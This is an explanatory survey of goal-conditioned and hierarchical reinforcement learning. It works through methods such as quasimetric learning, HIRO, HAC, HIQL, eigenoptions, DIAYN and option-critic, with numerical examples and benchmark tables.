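Contrastive learning turns goal reaching into a guessing game. Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to look at a state, an action and a possible goal, and to judge whether the goal came later in the same trajectory or from a random place in the data. The network's score f(s, a, g) is again a product of two lists of numbers, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), and training maximises

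log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

Here g⁺ is a state that did follow, g⁻ is a random state, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. A perfectly trained network gives the score

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

The numerator is the probability of finding the agent at g at a random later time, with nearer times weighted more heavily. The denominator is g's share of all states in the data. If g makes up 2% of all states but 8% of the states that follow a move to the right, that move scores log 4, or about 1.39. If g makes up 2% of the states that follow a move to the left, that move scores log 1, or 0. The policy picks the action with the highest score.

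This method needs no reward and, unlike Q-learning, does not build its estimates on other estimates. Its drawback in offline learning is that p(g | s, a) describes what the recorded agents went on to do. If they usually went elsewhere after a good first move, that move gets a low score, even though a better policy could go straight to the goal from there.

### Learning distances that add up

Quasimetric learning starts from the fact that a detour cannot be shorter than the best direct route. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for every state w

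d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

This is the *triangle inequality*. Unlike an ordinary distance, d can differ by direction. For example, a robot may drop off a ledge in one step but need twenty to climb back. A distance that obeys this inequality but may differ by direction is called a *quasimetric*.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use a network that can only represent quasimetrics, and train it to solve the following problem:

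maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

The limit on single steps, together with the triangle inequality, also limits every longer distance. Suppose one recording goes from A to B in three steps and another goes from B to C in four. Then d(A, C) can be at most 7. Training increases all distances until they reach such limits, so with enough data d(A, C) becomes the length of the shortest route. The agent can therefore combine parts of different recordings into a route that no single recording contains. The method assumes that actions have predictable results, because a step that succeeds only occasionally would still count as a distance of 1.

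### OGBench

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) created OGBench to compare methods that learn to reach goals offline. Its two main kinds of task are movement and manipulation. In the movement tasks, a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid robot must reach a place in a maze, or the ant must move a ball. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm rearranges cubes, operates several objects in a scene, or presses buttons until a panel of lights shows the right pattern. Each environment comes with recordings to learn from and five test problems, each with its own start and goal. Some versions give the agent camera images instead of exact positions.

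The "navigate" recordings contain long walks through the maze. The "stitch" recordings contain only short ones, so the agent has to join pieces from several recordings to cross the maze. The "play" recordings show an arm moving objects around without a particular task.

*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six reference methods. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them: an offline version of Q-learning, the contrastive and quasimetric methods, and HIQL, whose high-level policy sets subgoals.

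| Task and data | Q-learning | Contrastive | Quasimetric | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 27 | 68 | 46 |
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cube, play | 68 | 19 | 5 | 15 |
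| Two cubes, play | 40 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Scene, play | 51 | 19 | 5 | 38 |

No method does well on every task. The quasimetric method can join recordings when the robot is a simple point, but not when it is the ant or the humanoid. Q-learning fails in all the giant mazes and does best with the arm. The hardest tasks combine a large maze, a complicated body and short recordings. Even Ke and colleagues' hierarchical method, which averaged 37.5 over eleven tasks against HIQL's 23.2, scored 0 on the giant stitch mazes for the ant and the humanoid.

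*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) covers more of OGBench and reports an average success rate 14% above the strongest competitor across 100 tasks. Its policy does not take the goal as an input, so the result doesn't measure how well one policy reaches many different goals.

### Recursive value learning

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, September 2026) changes the order in which an agent learns its values. The value of a long route depends on the values of its parts. Most methods train on long and short routes in random order, so they often compute the values of long routes from short-route values that are still wrong. They also tend to pick the option with the highest estimated value at each update, which favours options whose values are overestimated.

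Jeon and Lee use a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, so a goal d steps away has a value of γᵈ. Lengths add up along a route, so values multiply. If w lies on a recorded route from s to g, the value of that route is

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The agent repeatedly halves a piece of a recording until only single steps remain, then learns values for the shortest pieces first. With γ = 0.9 and an eight-step piece, it starts by setting the value of each single step to 0.9. It combines these into four two-step values of 0.81, then two four-step values of about 0.66, and finally one eight-step value of about 0.43. Each midpoint is fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't choose the one with the highest estimated value.

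This gives the value of the route in the recording, which may be a poor one. A second kind of update looks for shortcuts. For a goal g taken from anywhere in the data, it pulls the value of a state towards the value n steps further along the recording:

V(sᵢ, g) → γⁿ V(sᵢ₊ₙ, g)

The training penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so the value moves towards that of the shortest route found so far. In the experiments, n was 25 or 100, depending on the task.

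Halving shortens the chain of estimates that depend on one another. For a route of 2,048 steps with n = 64, ordinary updates need a chain of 31 estimates, while recursive updates need 5. Jeon and Lee measured the effect in a line of states where one action moves forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. As the line grew from 256 to 2,048 states, the recursive method's errors barely changed. When they kept the halving but trained on the pieces in random order, long routes in the 2,048-state line had an average error of about 9 steps, nearly the same as with ordinary updates.

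On the five hardest OGBench tasks, which come with up to a billion recorded steps, the method reached an average success rate of 64%. The best earlier method, a hierarchical one called SHARSA, averaged 55%, and the best earlier flat agent averaged 49%.

| Task | Best earlier flat method | SHARSA | Recursive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle with 20 lights | 97 | 90 | 100 |
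| Puzzle with 24 lights | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 41 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The recursive method leads SHARSA overall only because of the humanoid maze. On the other four tasks, SHARSA averages 58.5% and the recursive method about 57%. The cube tasks have shorter horizons than the maze, so horizon length alone cannot explain why they are hard. Jeon and Lee do not settle why a hierarchy still helps on the cube tasks.

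Further tests support their account of the gains. When the agent learned long pieces before short ones, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. Cutting at random points instead of the midpoint slowed training but had almost no effect on success, so the order of learning seems to matter more than the exact cut. Removing the updates that look for shortcuts lowered success on ten standard tasks from 68% to 45%. Like relabelling and quasimetric learning, the method is limited by its assumption that actions have predictable outcomes. It needs this assumption because, when chance is involved, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

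### Choosing which goals to practise

An agent that learns online can also decide which goals to attempt, and this affects what it sees. Relabelling can only turn states the agent has already reached into goals, so it does not replace this choice.

An agent acting at random completes the earlier chain of twenty choices about once in a million attempts. If it instead aims for the first state it cannot yet reach reliably, it can repeat the choices it has already learned and needs only one lucky choice to get further, which takes two attempts on average. If one success were enough to learn each step, the agent would master the chain in about 40 attempts. Real agents need many more, but a goal just beyond their current ability still takes them to places where random actions can uncover something new.

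*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) applies this principle. The agent attempts a range of goals and records how often it reaches each. A second network learns to propose goals similar to those the agent reaches sometimes but not always, and the agent practises on these. As the agent improves, the proposed goals move farther out. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way learned to reach goals across a maze faster than one that practised on goals drawn evenly from the whole space.

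A simpler example comes from the robot arm experiments, where Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train the arm to lift a box when every target was in the air. They worked around this by starting half of the episodes with the box already in its grip. Later they found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. The arm can push the box to those targets, which probably gives it more chances to handle the box and eventually grasp it. They also found that an agent with relabelling learned faster when its goals varied than when every episode had the same goal, and they advise training on several goals even if only one matters.

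## How does a high-level policy learn to set subgoals for a low-level one?

A goal-conditioned policy needs a source of goals. In the four rooms, a designer could list the doorways as subgoals. In larger tasks, the high-level policy has to learn which subgoals are worth setting, usually while the low-level policy is still learning to reach them.

### The two-level loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent called HIRO, whose high-level policy sets a new subgoal every c steps. The low-level policy receives a subgoal reward after each primitive action. At the end of the c steps, the agent stores the starting state, the subgoal, the total task reward and the final state as one high-level experience.

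A subgoal in HIRO is a desired change in the state. After a move from s to s′ with subgoal g, the subgoal reward is minus the distance that remains:

r_sub = −‖s + g − s′‖

A robot at position 3 with the subgoal +10 has to reach position 13. If its first move takes it to position 5, it receives a reward of −8. The subgoal then becomes +8, which keeps the target at position 13.

Each level learns its own action values. The low-level value of taking action a in state s with subgoal g moves towards

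r_sub + γ Q_low(s′, g′, a′)

where g′ is the updated subgoal and a′ is the action the low-level policy would choose next. The high-level value of setting subgoal g in state s moves towards

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_c + γ Q_high(s_c, g_c)

Here R₁ to R_c are the task rewards, s_c is the state after c steps, and g_c is the subgoal the high-level policy would set there.

Options differ in length, so their discount factor is γᵏ. Here every subgoal lasts equally long, so using a single γ per decision doesn't favour any of them. It does give later rewards more weight than a discount of γ per primitive action would. HIRO uses γ = 0.99 at both levels, so if c is 10, the high-level discount is only about 0.999 per primitive action.

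### Why old experience becomes misleading

Suppose the high-level policy gives a robot the subgoal of moving 10 cells forward early in training, when the robot can barely walk. The robot moves 2 cells and falls over, and the agent stores an experience in which this subgoal led from cell 0 to cell 2. Once the low-level policy has learned to walk, the same subgoal takes the robot to cell 10. If the high-level policy keeps training on the old experience, it will undervalue a subgoal that now works well.

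Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*. The transition probabilities the high-level policy faces depend on what the low-level policy does, so they change as the low-level policy learns, even though the environment stays the same. The proof that options turn an MDP into an SMDP does not apply here because it covers only fixed options. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points out that exploration is a second cause. A low-level policy has to try random variations to learn, so the same subgoal may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

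One solution is to train the high-level policy only on fresh experience, but this requires far more interaction with the environment. Another is to train the low-level policy first and then freeze it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with a simulated ant, giving the low-level policy 2 million steps of practice on random subgoals. On a simple task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs, this worked better than joint training. It did worse on harder navigation tasks, probably because their stages require different movements, which the frozen policy could no longer learn.

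### FeUdal Networks: learning from the direction of travel

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a subgoal is a direction in a feature space that the high-level policy learns. A movement's match to a subgoal is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction, regardless of the movement's length. The low-level policy's subgoal reward is the average match between its recent movements and the subgoals it had at the time.

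The high-level policy learns from where the agent actually went. If s is the state when it sets subgoal g and s_c is the state c steps later, its parameters change in proportion to

A × ∇cos(s_c − s, g)

The gradient ∇ points towards a better match between g and the movement. The factor A is the reward the agent collected minus the expected reward. If the agent drifts north-east and collects more than expected, the subgoal for that state turns towards north-east, and if it collects less, the subgoal turns away. This update assumes that the low-level policy will eventually follow the directions it receives, which the subgoal reward trains it to do.

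A low-level policy can follow a direction more easily than it can reach an exact destination, and the same direction can be useful in many places. In a submarine game, for example, one learned subgoal made the agent surface for air.

The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with deadly traps and few rewards. The two-level agent solved the first room, worth 400 points, in fewer than 200 million training steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with a similar number of parameters needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points and stayed there until about 900 million. These results average the best five of many runs with different settings. Flat agents did better on *Alien*, *Seaquest* and *Breakout*.

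### HIRO: replacing the recorded subgoal

FeUdal Networks train on recent experience, while HIRO reuses old experience after correcting it. To correct each stored high-level experience, HIRO searches for a subgoal that would make the current low-level policy take the actions that the earlier version took.

The agent compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random subgoals near that change. It scores each candidate g̃ by how closely the current low-level policy μ would reproduce the recorded actions aᵢ:

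score(g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

The sum runs over the c steps, and g̃ᵢ is the candidate subgoal as updated at step i. Suppose the weak robot's first two actions had strengths 0.2 and 0.1. Given the subgoal +10, the current policy would use strengths 1 and 1, for a score of −½(0.64 + 0.81), or about −0.73. Given +2, it would use 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of −0.005. The agent therefore replaces +10 with +2. The corrected experience pairs a short movement with a modest subgoal, which is roughly what the current policy would produce.

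Relabelling the subgoal leaves the rewards unchanged, unlike relabelling the goal in hindsight experience replay, because the subgoal is the high-level policy's action and the task reward does not depend on it.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated ant received a reward at every step based on its distance from the target. The ant had to walk round a U-shaped corridor in the first task, push a block out of the way in the second, and push a block into a gap and cross over it in the third. The best HIRO policies found within 10 million steps succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts, respectively. A flat policy made almost no progress. An agent modelled on FeUdal Networks scored 0 on all three, but the researchers had no access to the original code and reproduced only the main design choices.

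Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks, but it fell clearly behind on the two with blocks. Non-stationarity can thus be a minor or a serious problem, depending on the task.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: assuming a perfect low-level policy

HIRO relies on an estimate of what the current low-level policy would do. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), Levy and colleagues instead train the high-level policy as if the low-level policy were already perfect. The low-level policy has at most H steps to reach a subgoal. If it stops somewhere else, the agent stores the state it reached as though that had been the subgoal. For the robot that received +10 and moved 2 cells, the agent stores an example in which the subgoal was +2 and the robot reached it.

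This substitute is called a *hindsight action*. It remains valid as the low-level policy improves, because a perfect policy given that subgoal would also have reached it. The reward must not depend on the low-level policy either, so HAC gives the high-level policy −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for one that does, instead of adding up rewards along the way. Each level also relabels its final goals, as in hindsight experience replay.

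Hindsight actions include only subgoals that the agent reached within H steps, so the high-level policy learns nothing from them about subgoals that are too far away. Its network may mistakenly give those subgoals high values, and the policy may start choosing them. HAC guards against this with *subgoal testing*. In a fraction of cases, the low-level policy must pursue the subgoal without random variation in its actions. If it fails, the high-level policy receives a penalty of −H.

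Suppose H is 5. A subgoal that is always out of reach produces only penalties, so its value approaches −5. A subgoal that the low-level policy could learn to reach, but can't yet, gets a mixture of penalties and hindsight experiences. If nine hindsight experiences imply a value of −3 and one failed test implies −5, the average is −3.2. The high-level policy then slightly prefers subgoals that already work, but can still choose ones that will work later.

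The same procedure can train more than two levels. Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and four simulated robot tasks. In every task, agents with three levels did better than agents with two, which did better than agents with one. The two-level agent also did much better than HIRO on the three tasks where they tested both: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and reaching with an ant.

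*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later tested both kinds of relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze and got the opposite result. Both sped up learning, but HIRO's kind did better. The form of the task reward may matter, because Levy and colleagues designed HAC for tasks that reward only success, whereas HIRO's original mazes rewarded every bit of progress. This evidence doesn't show that either method is better in general.

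### HRAC: keeping subgoals within reach

*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduces HRAC, a method that restricts the high-level policy to subgoals the agent could reach within k steps, where k is the number of steps between high-level decisions.

As in quasimetric learning, d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, here averaged over chance events. A cell just behind a wall can therefore be far away. The permitted subgoals are those with d(s, g) ≤ k.

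This restriction rules out distant subgoals, but Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agent can perform just as well without them. Suppose the best route to a distant subgoal passes through cell w after k steps. If the high-level policy sets w as the subgoal instead, a perfect low-level policy takes the same k steps, and the high-level policy can then choose the next subgoal from w. The proof assumes actions with predictable outcomes, an optimal low-level policy, and an environment where every state is reachable from every other.

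Calculating d exactly is about as hard as solving the whole goal-reaching problem. HRAC only needs to know whether d is above or below k. It records which explored states have occurred within k steps of one another and trains a network to recognise such pairs. The high-level policy then pays a penalty proportional to

max(d(s, g)/k − 1, 0)

With k = 10, the penalty term is 0 for a subgoal 8 steps away, 0.5 for one 15 steps away, and 2 for one 30 steps away. The penalty leaves the high-level policy with fewer subgoals to search through. It also helps the low-level policy succeed more often, which gives that policy more to learn from.

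Zhang and colleagues report that HRAC learns faster than HIRO and reaches better final performance on grid worlds and ant tasks. A follow-up, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), plotted the subgoals of both methods in an ant maze. HRAC set far fewer subgoals inside walls, where no policy could reach them.

### What a subgoal cannot express

Most of these methods also depend on how the agent describes a subgoal. HRAC uses a function φ that keeps only part of the state, such as the robot's position. If two states have the same value of φ, the low-level policy gets the same subgoal reward in both, even if the difference between them determines whether the task succeeds.

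Suppose a robot needs a key to open a chest and has to use a separate "grasp" action to pick it up. If subgoals specify only positions, the high-level policy can send the robot to the key but cannot set holding the key as a subgoal. Grasping earns no subgoal reward and uses up a step that could have brought the robot closer to its next position, so the low-level policy learns not to grasp. More training won't fix this, because no sequence of positions can specify that the robot should hold the key. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that losing information in the goal space can severely harm performance.

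The task reward that the low-level policy also receives in FeUdal Networks softens this problem. A version without it did worse.

A high-level policy can sometimes solve a task even when its subgoals leave out an object the task depends on. HIRO's subgoals described the ant's position and posture but not the movable block. The high-level policy could still solve the pushing task by choosing positions that made the ant push the block along the way.

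An agent could instead learn which features its subgoals should describe, but then the low-level policy begins training on subgoals that do not yet mean anything. When Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's raw states with a learned representation, success on all three navigation tasks fell to 0. They credit raw states with giving the low-level policy a clear signal from the first step. Their tasks had short, complete state descriptions, though. An agent that sees only camera images has more reason to learn a representation, because two images of almost the same situation can differ in thousands of pixels.

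### HIQL: subgoals from recordings

Offline learning changes the problem. The recordings stay the same however much the low-level policy improves, so a high-level policy can learn from states that really did follow one another. HIQL, a method from 2023, does this with a single value function V(s, g). Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, describe how it trains two policies. The high-level policy learns to predict the state k steps ahead in a recording, and the low-level policy learns to predict the next action. Each imitates some examples more strongly than others, with weights

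high level: exp(β[V(s_k, g) − V(s, g)])

low level: exp(β[V(s′, z) − V(s, z)])

Here s_k is the state k steps ahead, s′ is the next state, z is the subgoal, and β sets how strongly the policy favours examples that made progress.

Splitting the decision between two policies is meant to reduce the effect of errors in the value estimate V. When a goal is far away, one step in the right direction barely changes its value, and the error in the estimate can easily exceed that change. Reaching a subgoal many steps ahead changes the value more. The low-level policy then only needs value estimates for a nearby subgoal, which are more accurate.

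A simple model by Ke and colleagues makes it possible to put numbers on this. An agent on a line compares a state k steps closer to its target with one k steps further away. Its distance estimates have random errors that grow with the true distance T. If the typical error is 10% of the distance and the errors are independent, the probability of choosing the wrong state is

Φ(−2k / (0.1 √((T − k)² + (T + k)²)))

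where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Decision | Distance to target, T | Distance compared, k | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent picks a step | 100 | 1 | 44% |
| High-level policy picks a subgoal | 100 | 25 | 0.03% |
| Low-level policy picks a step | 25 | 1 | 29% |
| High-level policy picks a subgoal | 1,000 | 25 | 36% |

For a goal 100 steps away, the flat agent picks the right direction only slightly more often than it would by chance, while the high-level policy almost never picks the wrong one. The contrast is probably smaller in practice than in this model, because a network tends to make similar errors for neighbouring states, and these errors partly cancel out when the states are compared. The last row shows that if the subgoal distance stays at 25 steps, HIQL's high-level policy has the same problem as the flat agent once the goal is far enough away.

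HIQL is also weak at tasks that need precision, because its low-level policy acts to reach the subgoal and may miss the final goal. In one OGBench task, where a robot arm moves a single cube, HIQL succeeded in 41% of attempts and flat offline Q-learning in 99%.

### Chains of subgoals

Choi and colleagues address this weakness with a single network that outputs several subgoals, from the furthest from the agent to the nearest, and then an action. Each output depends on the current state, the final goal and the subgoals already produced. They took the idea from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The training targets are states at regular intervals along a recording, with weights similar to HIQL's.

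The largest gains came with the robot arm. On recordings labelled "noisy", success with two cubes rose from 2% with HIQL to 54%, and success with three cubes rose from 2% to 42%. The best competing methods reached 23% and 17%.

With two cubes, one subgoal worked best and adding more made the results worse. In the giant ant maze, two worked best, so long chains of subgoals do not explain these gains. The type of network mattered a great deal. Choi and colleagues used an MLP-Mixer, a simple design that mixes information across the positions in a sequence. When they replaced it with a Transformer, the design behind most language models, success with three cubes fell from 42% to 2%. Much of the improvement over HIQL may therefore come from the network and from keeping the final goal in view.

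### Refining a distant goal

Ke and colleagues let the number of subgoals vary with the distance to the goal. Their method starts by estimating how hard the final goal is to reach. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent heads straight for the goal. Otherwise, a planner proposes an intermediate target and the agent checks that target in the same way. This repeats until the agent finds a target within reach or hits a maximum number of rounds.

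The planner learns to prefer targets x that make the harder half of the journey as easy as possible, by minimising

max(D(s, x), D(x, g))

where D is the estimated difficulty of getting from one state to another. With a threshold of 10 steps and perfect halving, a goal 64 steps away becomes a target at 32, then 16, then 8. The planner doesn't have to find the exact middle. If each target were still 70% as far away as the last, six rounds would be enough. The first choices compare places that are far apart, so they can tolerate large errors in D.

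In the giant maze with a simple point robot and only short recordings, the method raised the success rate from HIQL's 0% to 57%. With the humanoid and long recordings, it raised the rate from HIQL's 12% to 42%. The method needed to stop refining at the right moment. On long recordings in the point maze, the full method reached 82%, but forcing it to refine exactly once, twice or three times reduced success to 69%, 37% and 17%, respectively. Picking subgoals at random from the recordings reduced it to 0%.

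Both 2026 methods were compared with HIQL on three of the same OGBench tasks. The table also includes SAW, which Choi and colleagues tested for comparison. SAW uses subgoals during training but produces a flat policy.

| Task and data | HIQL | SAW | Chain of goals | Coarse-to-fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, navigate | 46 | 68 | 79 | 82 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 65 | 73 | 78 | 68 |
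| Scene, play | 38 | 63 | 78 | 62 |

In the mazes, the two new methods differ by about as much as results vary between training runs. SAW beats HIQL on all three tasks and comes close to the new methods on some, so an agent may get part of the benefit of subgoals without setting any when it acts.

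## How can an agent discover useful abstract actions by itself?

HIRO and the methods that followed it learn which subgoals to set, but their designers still decide what a subgoal can describe. An agent that discovers its own abstract actions must learn where each one can start, how to carry it out and when it ends.

### Why there is no single test for a good option

Klissarov and colleagues define option discovery as constructing a set of options, including all three parts of each. Even a small grid has too many possible options to try them all. The four rooms have 104 cells, so there are 4¹⁰⁴, or about 4 × 10⁶², ways to assign one move to every cell, and each of these policies could stop in any combination of cells. The agent therefore needs a way to pick promising options before it knows how useful they will be.

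Researchers haven't agreed on what makes an option useful, because options can help in different ways, and a single option may not help in all of them. An option that leads to unfamiliar places helps the agent explore, but may be of little use once the agent has found the reward. An option that closely fits one task can speed up credit assignment on that task but become useless when the task changes. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what good structure is, or which problems it helps with.

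Each method therefore optimizes a substitute objective. Many also simplify the search by letting every option start in any state and stop with a fixed probability at each step. With a probability of 1/20, for example, options last 20 steps on average.

### Finding the doorways

A *bottleneck* is a small set of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as being in a doorway or holding the key to the next level of a game. Most methods for finding bottlenecks treat the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and a link wherever a single action can take the agent from one state to another.

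One measure is *betweenness*, which counts how often a state v lies on the shortest routes between other states:

b(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

The sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t, where σ_st is the number of shortest routes between them and σ_st(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. Suppose two rooms of 5 by 5 cells share one doorway. There are 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of cells in different rooms, and every route between them passes through the doorway, so the doorway scores 625. A corner on the far side of a room scores less than 3.

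Q-Cut instead looks for the fewest links between neighbouring states that must be removed to separate the agent's start from its goal. In the four rooms, cutting a room off from the others means blocking only its two doorways, while a cut through the middle of a room has to cross about five links. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate both methods on this grid. Once the agent has found the doorways, it creates an option for each one, with a subgoal reward for reaching it, and learns the option's policy in the usual way.

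Doorways depend on the layout, not the reward, so the same options remain useful when the object moves. But some of these methods need the agent to solve the task several times before they can identify a bottleneck, which is too late to help with exploration. Most also need an explicit graph, which an agent cannot build from camera images.

### Options from the shape of the environment

Spectral methods use the same graph but don't need to identify individual bottlenecks. They use the *graph Laplacian*, L = D − A, where A has a 1 for every pair of linked states and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each state's number of links on its diagonal. An eigenvector e of L assigns a number to every state and satisfies Le = λe. When λ is small, these numbers differ little between linked states. The first eigenvector assigns the same number to every state, so only the later ones distinguish between states.

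Take two tiny rooms with three cells each. The agent can step between any two cells in the same room, and the only link between the rooms joins c and d. The second eigenvector, scaled so that its largest value is 1, is:

| Cell | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

The eigenvector's values change little inside a room and a lot at the doorway. An *eigenoption* rewards the agent for moving along the eigenvector in one direction. If the option rewards lowering the value, the agent earns 0.44 + 1.12 + 0.44 = 2 by going from a to f through c and d. The option then stops, because no further move would earn anything. Unlike a bottleneck option, it takes the agent through the doorway to the far side of the next room. Later eigenvectors vary faster, so their options produce shorter trips.

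*Covering options* can be built from the second eigenvector alone. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the argument for them is that one option is enough to minimise the cover time, roughly how long an agent choosing at random takes to visit every state.

In large environments, neural networks can estimate the eigenvectors from experience. This creates a circular problem, because a good estimate requires data from the whole environment, and the agent needs good options to explore it. One solution is for the agent to derive rough options from what it has seen, use them to travel further, improve its estimate and options with the new data, and repeat.

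*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) does this with an agent called Wayfarer, which learns from screen images while it plays. One network estimates the eigenvectors. For each eigenvector except the first, which is constant, a second network learns one option that raises its value and another that lowers it. A third network learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to use a primitive action.

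Some features, such as a countdown timer, change slowly whatever the agent does, so an option could earn reward just by waiting. Wayfarer therefore also trains the first network to infer the agent's actions from what happens on screen, which favours features the agent controls.

Lintunen and Machado report that Wayfarer achieved the best results so far on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. The largest gains were in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where FeUdal Networks had also made progress, and in *Private Eye*. Wayfarer seems to use options mostly at the edge of the area it has explored and to return to primitive actions as places become familiar. Lintunen and Machado had not released their code when they published in October 2026, so other researchers still have to confirm the results.

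### Skills that an observer can tell apart

An agent can also look for skills that have clearly different effects. This idea comes from *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Rewarding empowerment means rewarding control for its own sake, which connects it to the later argument that agents tend to keep their options open.

*Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, is a 2019 method that gives each skill a label z and trains a single policy that takes the label as input. Its objective is

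J = I(s; z) + H(a | s) − I(a; z | s)

The *mutual information* I(s; z) measures how much a look at the state s tells an observer about which skill is running. The *entropy* H(a | s) measures how unpredictable the actions are. The last term removes any credit for skills that differ only in their actions and not in the states they visit. The objective simplifies to

J = H(z) − H(z | s) + H(a | s, z)

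so a good set of skills uses many labels, makes the label easy to guess from the state, and otherwise keeps its actions as random as possible.

In practice, DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(z | s) that skill z is running in state s. The reward for the skill is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is how often the agent picks that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/4. Using logarithms to base 2, the rewards for a well-trained discriminator are:

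| What the four skills do | q(z given s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All wander through every room | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two share one room, two share another | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each goes to its own room | 1 | 2 |
| Each stays in its own corner of the first room | 1 | 2 |

In the last two rows, four skills that barely leave the starting point earn as much reward as four that cover the whole grid, because the discriminator can identify both sets perfectly. Klissarov and colleagues note that skills learned this way tend to cover only a small area. Later methods address this weakness by adding a reward for moving a long way.

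DIAYN's skills can also have unpredictable effects, which makes them hard to combine. A method called DADS deals with this by rewarding a skill when its outcome is likely under that skill and unlikely otherwise:

log q(s′ | s, z) − log q(s′ | s)

If a skill leads to state s′ with probability 0.8, and the average probability over all skills is 0.2, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2. A simulated ant trained with DADS, without any task reward, learned skills that took it along clearly different paths. A planner can chain these skills because the agent has learned where each one leads.

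### Learning options from the task reward

None of these objectives depends on the task, so an agent may learn many skills it has no use for. Option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), trains everything on the task reward instead. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns their policies by making actions with higher values more likely, much as a flat agent would.

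The stopping rule has its own update. When the agent arrives in state s′ with option o running, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

The parameters ψ of the termination function then change in proportion to

−A(s′, o) × ∇β(s′, o)

The agent becomes less likely to stop option o if it is better than the alternatives, which makes A positive, and more likely to stop it if it is worse.

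This rule tends to leave the agent without useful options. If the high-level policy always takes the best option, V(s′) is the largest of the option values, so A can never be above zero. Suppose continuing east is worth 0.50 and the best alternative is worth 0.55. Then A = −0.05, and the stopping probability rises. Because A is never positive, the rule never lowers that probability in any state, and options shrink towards a single step. In other runs, the agent ends up using one option for the entire task. The objective allows both outcomes because primitive actions alone can achieve the best possible reward.

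The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost* c for switching, which the agent adds to A. With c = 0.1, the sum in the example is −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent learns to continue. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes c as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one. The designer still has to find the right margin for each environment. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains the stopping rule on a separate objective that favours options that end in predictable places.

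Option-critic's best-known result is that agents in the four rooms reach the goal faster when they have more options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether longer actions contribute to this improvement. They compared ordinary option-critic with a version that stops every option after one step, then trained the one-step version again with 10% random actions inside the options. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000 and no random actions inside the options during the test.

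| Number of options | Learned stopping | Always one step | One step, random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 | 55 |
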